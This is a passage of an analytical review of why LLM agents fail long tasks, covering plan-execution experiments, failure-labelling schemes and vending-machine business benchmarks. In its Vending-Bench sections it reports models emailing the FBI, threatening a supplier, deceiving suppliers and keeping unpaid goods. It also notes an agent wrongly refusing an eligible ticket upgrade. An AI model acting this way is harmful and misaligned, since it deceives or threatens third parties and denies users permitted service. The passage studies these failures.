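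The percentages depend on judging whether an agent followed its plan, which people also find difficult. Two human annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. The low rates show that agents often depart from their plans, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

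#### Giving the executor one part at a time

Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with four executors that build the plan into the software. The predefined executor gives the model one subtask at a time from a fixed plan. The sequential executor also gives the model one subtask at a time, but can revise the remaining plan after each one. The hierarchical executor breaks goals into smaller and smaller subtasks. The search executor runs up to four different plans, restarting the environment each time, and has a model judge which run went best.

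The best of these executors for each benchmark raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers identified the best one by trying all four on every task. The gains were smaller when the model chose an executor for each task itself.

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No plan | Plan in context only | Executor the model chose | Best executor |
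|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference and sometimes hurt performance. On Mind2Web, none of the executors beat the agent that had no plan. When the models chose an executor for each task, their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks.

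Agents seem to fail only partly because they don't follow their plans, since enforcing a plan still leaves many tasks unsolved. The predefined executor, which comes closest to simply enforcing a plan, scored 55.6% on ALFWorld and 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about eight points and one point higher, respectively, than having the plan in context.

The executors didn't enforce every step, either. On ALFWorld, the instructions for three of the four executors called the subtask or plan a "hint" and told the model to ignore it if the task needed something else. On SWE-bench Verified, the hierarchical executor was the most successful even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only about 16% of the subtasks it had planned. This executor may have done better because it used smaller subtasks and called the model more often, rather than because it followed the plan more closely.

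Ratings of the written plans also predicted success poorly. A judge model, given only the task and the plan, scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans for the ordinary loop scored 2.84 on average but led to 48% success, while its plans for the search executor scored 2.53 and led to about 91%. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.18. Success may depend mostly on execution, or the judge may have been unable to recognise a good plan, particularly since it wasn't given the objects' locations.

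### How much comes from extra attempts

The search executor ran 3.35 plans per task on average, so some of its gain must come from having several chances. To measure this, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same kind of judge choose the best run. They also calculated how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the score the agent would get with a perfect judge.

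| Benchmark and model | One run | Three runs, judge chooses | At least one of three succeeds | Search executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

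For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, extra attempts explain only a small part of the search executor's gain. Three runs with the judge added about nine points, while the search executor added 48. The hierarchical executor, which doesn't run competing plans, also reached 84.0%.

In the other rows, extra attempts could explain more of the improvement. Qwen3.6-35B's three runs on ALFWorld would have come within four points of the search executor if the judge had always chosen correctly. On WebArena, the search executor did much better than three runs with the actual judge but about the same as three runs with a perfect one, so it may have produced runs that were easier to judge, or more successful runs for the judge to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, three runs without a plan did slightly better than the search executor. They scored 41.0%, a little under half of the way from a single run (38.4%)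 to the hierarchical executor (44.2%).

The comparison changes the executor and adds several different plans at the same time. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also repeated the runs that had a plan in context, because the plan and the number of attempts would then have been roughly equal and only the executor would have changed.

The search executor also needs to restart the environment before every attempt, which is easy in a simulated kitchen or a code repository but not on a live database.

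### When leaving the plan is right

An agent can depart from its plan without making a mistake. In ALFWorld, the model doesn't know where objects are when it writes the plan, so any location it names is a guess. In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. Its plan listed the fridge and the countertop as possible places to find the tomato. The agent opened the fridge, then found the tomato on the countertop. If the plan had mentioned only the fridge, going on to the countertop would still have been correct, but the program would have counted a missing step.

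The same agent then spent the rest of the run at the microwave, putting the tomato in, opening and closing the door, and taking the tomato out again. The plan was still correct, but the agent failed to carry it out and never went to the bin.

A useful measure would distinguish between these two kinds of departure by whether the agent had learned something that made the next step wrong. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent whose executor is instructed to check, before acting, whether the facts behind a subgoal still hold. If one appears false, the executor describes the evidence and asks the planner to reconsider. If the disagreement doesn't affect the next useful action, the executor can continue. In the database migration, an executor with these instructions could report that a colleague had renamed the columns, but it would have no reason to skip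 the backup.

### What replanning adds

Aghzal and colleagues let their web agents replan once after a subgoal had failed repeatedly. They report that replanning substantially increased GPT-5 nano's overall success and the share of subgoals it completed, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. They didn't give the agents a second try with the original plan, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

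The new plans worked better but looked less like the human ones. The share of human steps that the plans matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for English plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. The share of steps in the English plans that had any human counterpart fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. (The 70.6% is from the paper's table and is consistent with the rest of the data, but the paper's text has 79.6%.) Resemblance to a human plan is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, since an agent that has explored a website may find a route that works better for it.

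The comparison may also make the new plans look worse than they are. Missing steps in PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, but the instructions told models to list only the remaining steps if they could save part of the old plan, so the agent may have already completed some of the "missing" steps. That can't fully explain the rise, because missing steps didn't increase in the English plans.

Erdogan and colleagues tested more frequent replanning, with a new plan after every action. This raised the success rate from 43.6% to 53.9% with the trained executor and from 29.6% to 44.2% with the untrained one. In one of their examples, the agent is asked to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The first plan can't name this person, but once the agent opens the list of contributors, the planner can write the name into the next plan, which then also serves as the agent's memory.

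A planner that reads the page after every action takes over some of the executor's work, so part of the gain in these experiments could come from better execution rather than better planning. This may be why the untrained executor gained more.

In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, replanning had mixed effects. The sequential executor, which can replan, beat the predefined one on ALFWorld by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about 2 points better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 6 to 8 points worse for the other two models. A revised plan can be worse than the original, and it can't reverse some mistakes, such as choosing a trap at the first step in the knowledge-graph tests.

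Agents may not need to reconsider their plans after every step. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of answering about 3,000 questions using databases and documents. For example, to find out whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google, an agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company and compare the two companies. A step-by-step agent chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result. The other kind of agent writes all four calls in advance, with placeholders for results it doesn't know yet. Software then makes the calls, and the model replans only if one fails.

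Otani and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and found no statistical evidence that planning step by step was more accurate than planning in advance. Planning in advance used only a third to a half as many tokens. The researchers suggest that full plans seemed fragile in earlier studies because the agents couldn't replan when something went wrong.

This is consistent with the large gain Erdogan and colleagues found. They compared replanning after every action with never replanning, so they didn't test whether replanning only after a failure would have done as well. The websites they used were also less predictable than a database, and their agents could change things as well as look them up.

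When software carries out the whole plan, the model can't make the execution error of losing its place between calls. If the step-by-step agents had often made that error, planning in advance should have been more accurate. Either the error was rare on these questions, or the step-by-step agents made up for it by adapting to each result.

An agent that replans only after a failure must first detect the failure. In these experiments, software could recognise a failed database call because the call returned no valid result. An empty backup file or a plausible but false refund status wouldn't trigger replanning, so the agent would continue with its old plan.

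## Studies that label the errors in failed runs

Labelling studies start from runs that have already failed. A person or a language model reads each trajectory and picks the cause of the failure from a fixed list. Unlike experiments that change the plan or the executor, this method doesn't require tasks that researchers can rerun, and it lets them study ordinary failures in large numbers. But the label is a judgment made after the fact, and usually nobody checks whether the agent would have succeeded without the mistake.

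### METR's hand-labelled failures

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR researchers read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and gave each run one label.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
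| Other | 1 | 1 |

METR labeled 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's as planning failures, a difference of only two runs. It used this label only for plans that seemed unworkable in themselves or relied on tools that could not have done the job.

The fall in repeated actions, from 12 to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. METR takes it as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. But the two models had different harnesses. GPT-4's harness ran the one command the model proposed at each step. o1's harness had the model propose six commands, three that followed its plan and three that ignored it, and rate them all, then ran the highest-rated one. An agent with six options at every step is less likely to get stuck on one of them, whichever model it uses.

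In half of its failed runs, o1 abandoned the task by submitting a nonsensical answer or one it hadn't checked, often before it had looked at all the code it needed. METR suggests that this may be because the tasks o1 failed were harder, since it had solved many of the ones GPT-4 failed. The label doesn't distinguish bad planning from bad execution, because o1 may never have planned to check its answer or may have planned a check and skipped it.

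### HORIZON's 3,132 runs

HORIZON, the benchmark that sorts failures into seven categories, attributes a much larger share of them to planning. Its researchers collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in April 2026, and 1,995 of them failed.

The researchers made tasks longer by adding subtasks. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started with ones that GPT-5-mini had completed every time. In one of the longer web tasks, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush, then the cost of the user's latest cancelled order, then the cost of the latest pending order.

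Success fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest robot-arm tasks but only 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%. If each length had added one subtask of the same difficulty, with independent errors, GPT-5-mini would have completed about 74% of the longest tasks. Either the added subtasks were harder, or combining subtasks created new difficulties. Web agents' success dropped steeply after only a few added subtasks, while operating-system and database agents could handle more. Some of the first drop on web and operating-system tasks may be an artefact, because some of the perfect scores used to select tasks for the benchmark were probably luck.

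A language model then assigned each failure to one of the seven categories:

- environment errors, such as a page that fails to load or a change the agent doesn't detect
- instruction errors, where the request is unclear or the agent only partly understands it
- planning errors
- false assumptions, such as an invented email address
- catastrophic forgetting, where the agent stops applying something it was told or had worked out
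- memory limitations, where the history no longer fits in the context window
- history error accumulation, where an early mistake distorts everything built on it

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
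| Database | 53 | 79.3% | false assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arm | 78 | 94.9% | |

### Do planning and memory failures come to dominate?

The HORIZON researchers conclude that planning errors and catastrophic forgetting are the main bottlenecks on long tasks. Planning is the most common label in every domain, but it covers both faulty single actions and bad decompositions of a task. The researchers say bad decomposition is especially common, but the percentages by domain don't separate the two.

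The robot-arm figure was also almost bound to be high, because the model only writes a list of movements, so almost any failure will look like a bad plan. In one example, the list tells the arm to grasp a second cube while it is still holding the first. The operating-system agent works one command at a time and can fail in many more ways, and its share of planning errors is less than half the robot arm's. That can't fully explain the gap, though, because web agents also work one action at a time, and planning errors account for three-quarters of their failures.

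The claim about forgetting doesn't match the numbers. Memory limitations, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together caused 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures, and memory limitations alone caused 18.3%, so forgetting caused at most 2.5%. By the same subtraction, forgetting caused at most 4.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures. Memory limitations were a serious problem for GPT-5-mini but caused only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures.

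The 72.5% of failures classed as "process-level" include environment errors, instruction errors and history error accumulation as well as planning errors, so this figure is not the share due to planning. The breakdown by model implies a different process-level share, about 85%. Planning errors alone make up about 51% of all failures when calculated from the breakdown by domain and 57% when calculated from the breakdown by model, so all these percentages are approximate.

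HORIZON's most important claim about long tasks is that the mix of failures shifts as tasks get longer. The appendix with the full results breaks the labels down by domain and model, but not by task length. HORIZON shows that agents fail more often on longer tasks and that its judge often labels those failures as planning errors, but not that planning causes a larger share of failures at forty steps than at ten.

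HORIZON's judge assigned the category "history error accumulation" to only 0.1% of operating-system failures, about one run, and to none elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that small errors don't build up, because the category describes how a mistake spreads, while the others describe types of mistake. A judge looking for the point where a run first went wrong will usually find a mistake that fits one of the other categories.

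### One failed run under two schemes

METR describes a run in which GPT-4 Turbo had to debug a small amount of Python code. The model put a backslash in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. It tried many times to fix the error, never understood it, and gave up.

The best label under METR's definitions is "repeating failed actions". The plan to edit the file was workable, but the model made an execution error and failed to recover from it. Under HORIZON's definitions, the same run contains a planning error, because HORIZON lists syntax errors among its examples of planning errors at the level of a single action.

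Someone using HORIZON's scheme could also argue that the run belongs under history error accumulation, whose examples include repeating an action that has already failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a third scheme, which divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action, with no planning category. Under this scheme, the same run would probably count as a "step loop", a type of control-flow failure.

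METR's results depend heavily on the definition of a planning error. For web tasks, HORIZON counts stopping too early as a planning error when the goal is clear. If METR had counted abandoned tasks this way, planning would account for 69% of o1's failures instead of 19%. Counting repeated actions as planning errors too would raise the share to 75%. For GPT-4, the share would rise from 13% to 39%, and then to 77%. HORIZON's overall share of 51% to 57% is well inside both ranges, so the two studies may have labeled similar failures differently.

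HORIZON's categories also overlap. Its appendix gives a rule for sorting the example failures, which classifies an action that violates an explicit constraint as an instruction error and puts dropping an earlier constraint further down the list. The agent that proposes deleting an index on the payments tables violates an explicit constraint, but the researchers list this failure as catastrophic forgetting.

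*Agent Planning Benchmark* lets one sample have several errors, all of which count as planning failures. Its percentages can add up to more than 100%, so they aren't comparable with those from METR, which assigns each run exactly one cause.

### What agreement between annotators measures

Researchers usually test a labelling scheme by having two people label the same runs and calculating Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the share of runs on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

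Suppose two people sort 40 runs into planning and execution failures, and each labels 30 as planning failures. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 25 runs. If they agree on 34, that is 9 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 15 more, so kappa is 9/15, or 0.6.

HORIZON's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.61 on 40 failed runs, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way because the sample is small. Chance agreement is lower with seven categories than with two, so they probably agreed on fewer than 34 runs, perhaps about 30. The annotators were experts and had the definitions in front of them, but they seem to have disagreed about the cause of about one failure in four.

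The model judge's labels had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator's, also on 40 runs, which is higher than the kappa between the two human annotators. This may be chance, or the judge may apply the categories much as that annotator does, in which case any bias the annotator has would also affect the labels on the other failures.

A high kappa shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but they may still be wrong about the cause of a failure. Two annotators using HORIZON's definitions will agree that GPT-4 Turbo's backslash was a planning error, while two using METR's will agree that it wasn't.

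### Failures in teams of agents

Annotators agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.88, in a study of systems where several language models take different roles and pass work to one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. By the time of the NeurIPS conference, its dataset contained more than 1,600 annotated runs. The models it analysed, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

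*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares for the original set of runs:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | unclear roles, disobeying the task, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent |
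| Checking the result | 21.30% | stopping too early, accepting a wrong answer |

None of these groups corresponds to planning. The largest, whose name sounds closest to it, combines mistakes by the people who designed the system with execution failures such as repeating a step. A team can also have a third kind of problem that a single agent doesn't have, in which an agent with a good plan fails to pass on a fact that another agent needs.

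Translating the labels into another scheme doesn't solve this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has its own categories for agents that keep their information private from one another, and matches them only approximately to the nearest ones in MAST. Several of its categories have no equivalent in MAST, and three MAST categories have none in its scheme.

A label can also describe a real mistake that didn't cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. Incorrect verification, or accepting a wrong result as correct, was the label that best distinguished the two.

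| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained this mistake, so finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Studying only failed runs can't show how often the mistake occurs in successful ones.

### Finding the step that decided the run

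Calling a mistake the cause of a failure implies that the run would have succeeded without it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They call a mistake a "decisive error" if the run would have succeeded had the mistake been replaced with a correct action and everything afterwards also gone correctly. If a run has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

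Taken literally, this definition blames too much on early mistakes. Suppose the agent in the database migration mistypes a command at step three, fixes it at step four, and deletes the wrong table at step forty. If someone corrects step three and every later action is correct, the migration succeeds, so the harmless typo counts as the decisive error. The annotators avoided this in practice by looking for the most serious mistakes. Choosing the earliest of these still tends to put the blame on planning, since agents usually plan before they act.

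The researchers built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating them, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and discussed those until they agreed. They had to visit web pages themselves to judge whether a web agent had missed a fact or the pages never contained it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same job. Depending on the method, it received the whole record at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The averages below cover both kinds of system in the dataset, and tests with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task.

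| Method | Found the responsible agent | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, barely more often than random guessing, which does fairly well here because many of the runs had at most ten steps. Every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the longest runs (93 to 130 steps), which matter most for explaining failures on long tasks.

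Near misses were more common. On the hand-built team of agents, whose records were longer, GPT-4o picked a step within five of the right one 43% of the time when it read the whole record. The thinking models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 weren't consistently better than GPT-4o. All three models are well behind today's best, so current judges may be more accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still cites these results to warn that a complete record can end up "attached to the wrong explanation".

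HORIZON's judge had an easier task because it only had to choose a category, and it could choose the right one while pointing to the wrong step. Totals can also be more reliable than individual labels. In Who&When, all three methods correctly identified which member of the hand-built team caused the most failures, despite many mistakes on individual runs. Totals can be accurate if the judge's mistakes roughly cancel out, but a judge that regularly misses silent errors would get the totals wrong too.

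### Why the first visible error need not be the cause

Some early errors do no harm. METR gave agents a task that involved an unfamiliar programming interface, along with a file documenting it. The agents typically guessed how the interface worked, got an error message, and only then read the file. Successful runs also began this way. If a run that began this way later failed for another reason, an annotator who blamed the first visible error would be choosing a guess that the agent had already corrected.

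In other runs, the agent makes the error before anything looks wrong. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent builds a table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses this table, and every query runs without an error message. The first sign of the mistake may be a total that looks too high, many steps later. A step missing from a plan is even harder to see, because nothing appears in the trajectory at the point where the agent should have thought of it.

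Several errors can also occur in the same run. In another HORIZON example, the agent is looking for reviews of a brush from Sephora. It has an online shop open that probably sells the brush, but it decides that it has to go to Sephora's website. It tries to get there through a homepage, ends up at an address where no server is running, and then tries the same address twice more.

The first visible error is the browser's error page, which suggests a problem with the environment. The decision to leave the shop came earlier and looks like a planning error, though it might have done no harm if the address had worked. Trying the same address again was a recovery error. The agent might have found the reviews if it had avoided any one of these three problems, so picking a single cause is partly a matter of convention.

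Repeating the failed operation under different conditions gives better evidence. *Aegis* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 often failed after gathering all the information it needed. Misuse of that information accounted for 75% of failures in an airline workload, 88% in a retail one, 60% in a file system and 33% in customer-relationship software. When the researchers removed the surrounding context, the model could consistently perform the failed operations and apply the airline's or shop's rules correctly.

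These failures therefore didn't come from an inability to do the individual steps, which a study couldn't have established by reading the trajectories alone. But that doesn't make them all execution failures. In some cases, the agent wrongly concluded that a rule prohibited something, such as upgrading an eligible ticket, and told the customer it was impossible. An agent that misapplies a rule this way may then make a bad plan.

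### The pattern across 27 papers

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) covers 27 papers on 19 benchmarks. It groups more than sixty types of error from these papers into six clusters: tool use, planning, decline over long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement. The paper describes itself as a narrative synthesis rather than a systematic review, and accepts that other researchers might draw the boundaries differently.

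Six of the papers focus on decline over long tasks and five on planning. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, so they can't show which problem is more common. Individual studies can also favor one explanation. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), for example, treats the planner as the first and fundamental part of an agent and names planning and error correction as the critical weaknesses.

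Albayaydh and colleagues find it reassuring that separate groups arrived at similar categories, but some of the similarity is superficial. They match MAST's categories with their clusters for coordination and faulty measurement, but MAST's verification failures are about agents that don't check their own work properly, whereas the measurement cluster is about benchmarks with weak tests or leaked answers. They also cite METR's results to suggest that long runs fail more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord's later analysis of METR's data found that success falls more slowly than a constant rate predicts.

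The synthesis is more useful for its evidence that poor planning and decline over long tasks are different problems. In one study it covers, web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. Most failures came from losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops. The tasks hadn't changed, so they shouldn't have needed a better plan.

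The main evidence on planning comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must plan a trip of several days under many constraints, such as a budget. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that combined such a model with external checkers reached about 65%. In the benchmark's own error analysis, some failures came from agents not looking up the right information. Others came from agents losing sight of the whole trip while working on one part, or losing track of which constraints they had already met. Losing track of what has been done is normally an execution problem, but here it happened while the agent was still planning.

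## Memory, recovery and consistency in long jobs

Agents may also lose track of their work simply because a job is long. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with the easy but very long job of running a simulated vending machine.

### Selling snacks for 2,000 messages

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders products by email and sets prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a helper agent stocks the machine and collects the cash, as a person on site would. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000, so it has a scratchpad and two databases for notes.

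A workable plan is short: order popular products, wait for them to arrive, stock the machine and repeat. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, do it for five hours. That person ended with $844 in cash and stock.

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
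| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that weekends were busier, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The instructions were the same each time, so a general inability to plan the business can't explain the bad runs.

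Breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake about delivery times. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The products often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported that they weren't there. The agent could have fixed this by waiting or checking again.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. o3-mini started describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a wholesaler legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, and it began selling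 again.

The original plan in these runs was sound. The agent was wrong about where its products were, which is an execution failure, and then failed to recover. Closing the business was bad replanning, because the original plan still worked.

### Whether a full memory caused the breakdowns

Once the 30,000-token memory is full, each new message pushes out old ones. If lost messages caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped soon after that point. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not be the only cause.

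That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation for the other eight models rises to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so its row may come from a single run. But the higher correlation is weak evidence too, because a model that does little each day takes more days to fill its memory and would also take more days to break down if breakdowns depended on the number of messages.

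Individual runs are better evidence of whether a full memory caused the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted only about 18 days, while its memory usually took 51 to fill, and the delivery date it misunderstood came from a recent email. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. Each setting had only five runs, with widely spread results, so the ranking could be due to chance. But if the problem were a shortage of space, larger memories should have helped.

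### Vending-Bench 2

Those models are now old, and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has replaced it with a version that lasts a full simulated year. The new version adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and the score is the final money balance. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent can see up to 69,000 tokens at once.

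GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. If one of GPT-6 Astra's runs had collapsed and ended near the starting $500, the model's spread would have been at least three times as large. Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs.

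Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average, although nobody has shown this in practice. A large shortfall with a narrow spread looks more like a steady but mediocre strategy than occasional breakdowns. But small execution errors that occur in every run, such as restocking late, could produce the same totals.

The money balance also measures more than coherence. Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

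### Twenty machines and a notebook

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger version of the job and compared them with an ordinary program. The agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and a visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. When the conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it, but the agent has a notebook that survives compaction.

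The ordinary program uses fixed rules to estimate demand from the last 30 days, restock each week and adjust prices by trial and error. Its plan is simple, but it can't lose track of its stock or what it was doing.

| | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
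| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. Every run started with the same conditions and random seed, so the differences in results come from the agents' decisions and their effects on demand.

The weaker agents had problems with both planning and execution. Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice of products scored about half as well as the program's, which is a planning weakness. The model also left machines empty on a quarter of machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable products. That could be poor execution or an overcautious plan for avoiding visit fees.

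Agents also repeated mistakes, sometimes after correcting them. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. The bundle included a product that hadn't sold in that period, and Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of it when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. After the simulator rejected the orders, GLM-5.3-Flash sent all three units to one machine. Five days later, it placed the same four impossible orders and made the same correction.

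Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such errors are. They also found that in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the job than early on, although holidays and weather may have contributed.

### Dropped, distorted or ignored

In the database migration, the harness may drop the instruction about the payments tables to make room in the context window. In the original Vending-Bench, the agent can no longer see anything older than the latest 30,000 tokens unless it has written it down. A larger context window would delay the loss of the payments instruction, and keeping the instruction permanently in the prompt would prevent it.

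A summary can distort an agent's instructions or its record of progress. "Never touch the payments tables" might become "be careful with payments", or a backup the agent had only started might be recorded as complete. The agent then works from a false record, and enlarging the context window afterwards won't restore the original.

Even an accurate summary may leave out what the agent needs. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that compaction in long coding sessions can erase the reason an attempted fix failed, so the agent may try the same fix again. In AutoVend, Kimi K3 issued 49 restocking orders after seeing a correct total of 4,701 units in the warehouse. The simulator rejected all of them because the warehouse didn't have enough of the specific products ordered, which the total didn't show.

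Finally, the instruction may still be in the context window but have no effect on what the agent does. The PlanBench-XL agents, for example, often did not use a helpful tool that had just appeared in their search results. More storage doesn't help, and a longer context may make the problem worse by surrounding the instruction with more text.

A trajectory often doesn't show whether an agent lost information or failed to use it. GLM-5.3-Flash may have repeated its impossible orders because compaction had removed the earlier rejection, or because it failed to use a rejection that was still in its context. Researchers could check by saving the exact text the model received before it repeated the orders. If the rejection was missing, the memory system had lost it. The model had failed to use the rejection if it was in the text and repeating it just before the decision stopped the error.

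### Notes, summaries and checkpoints

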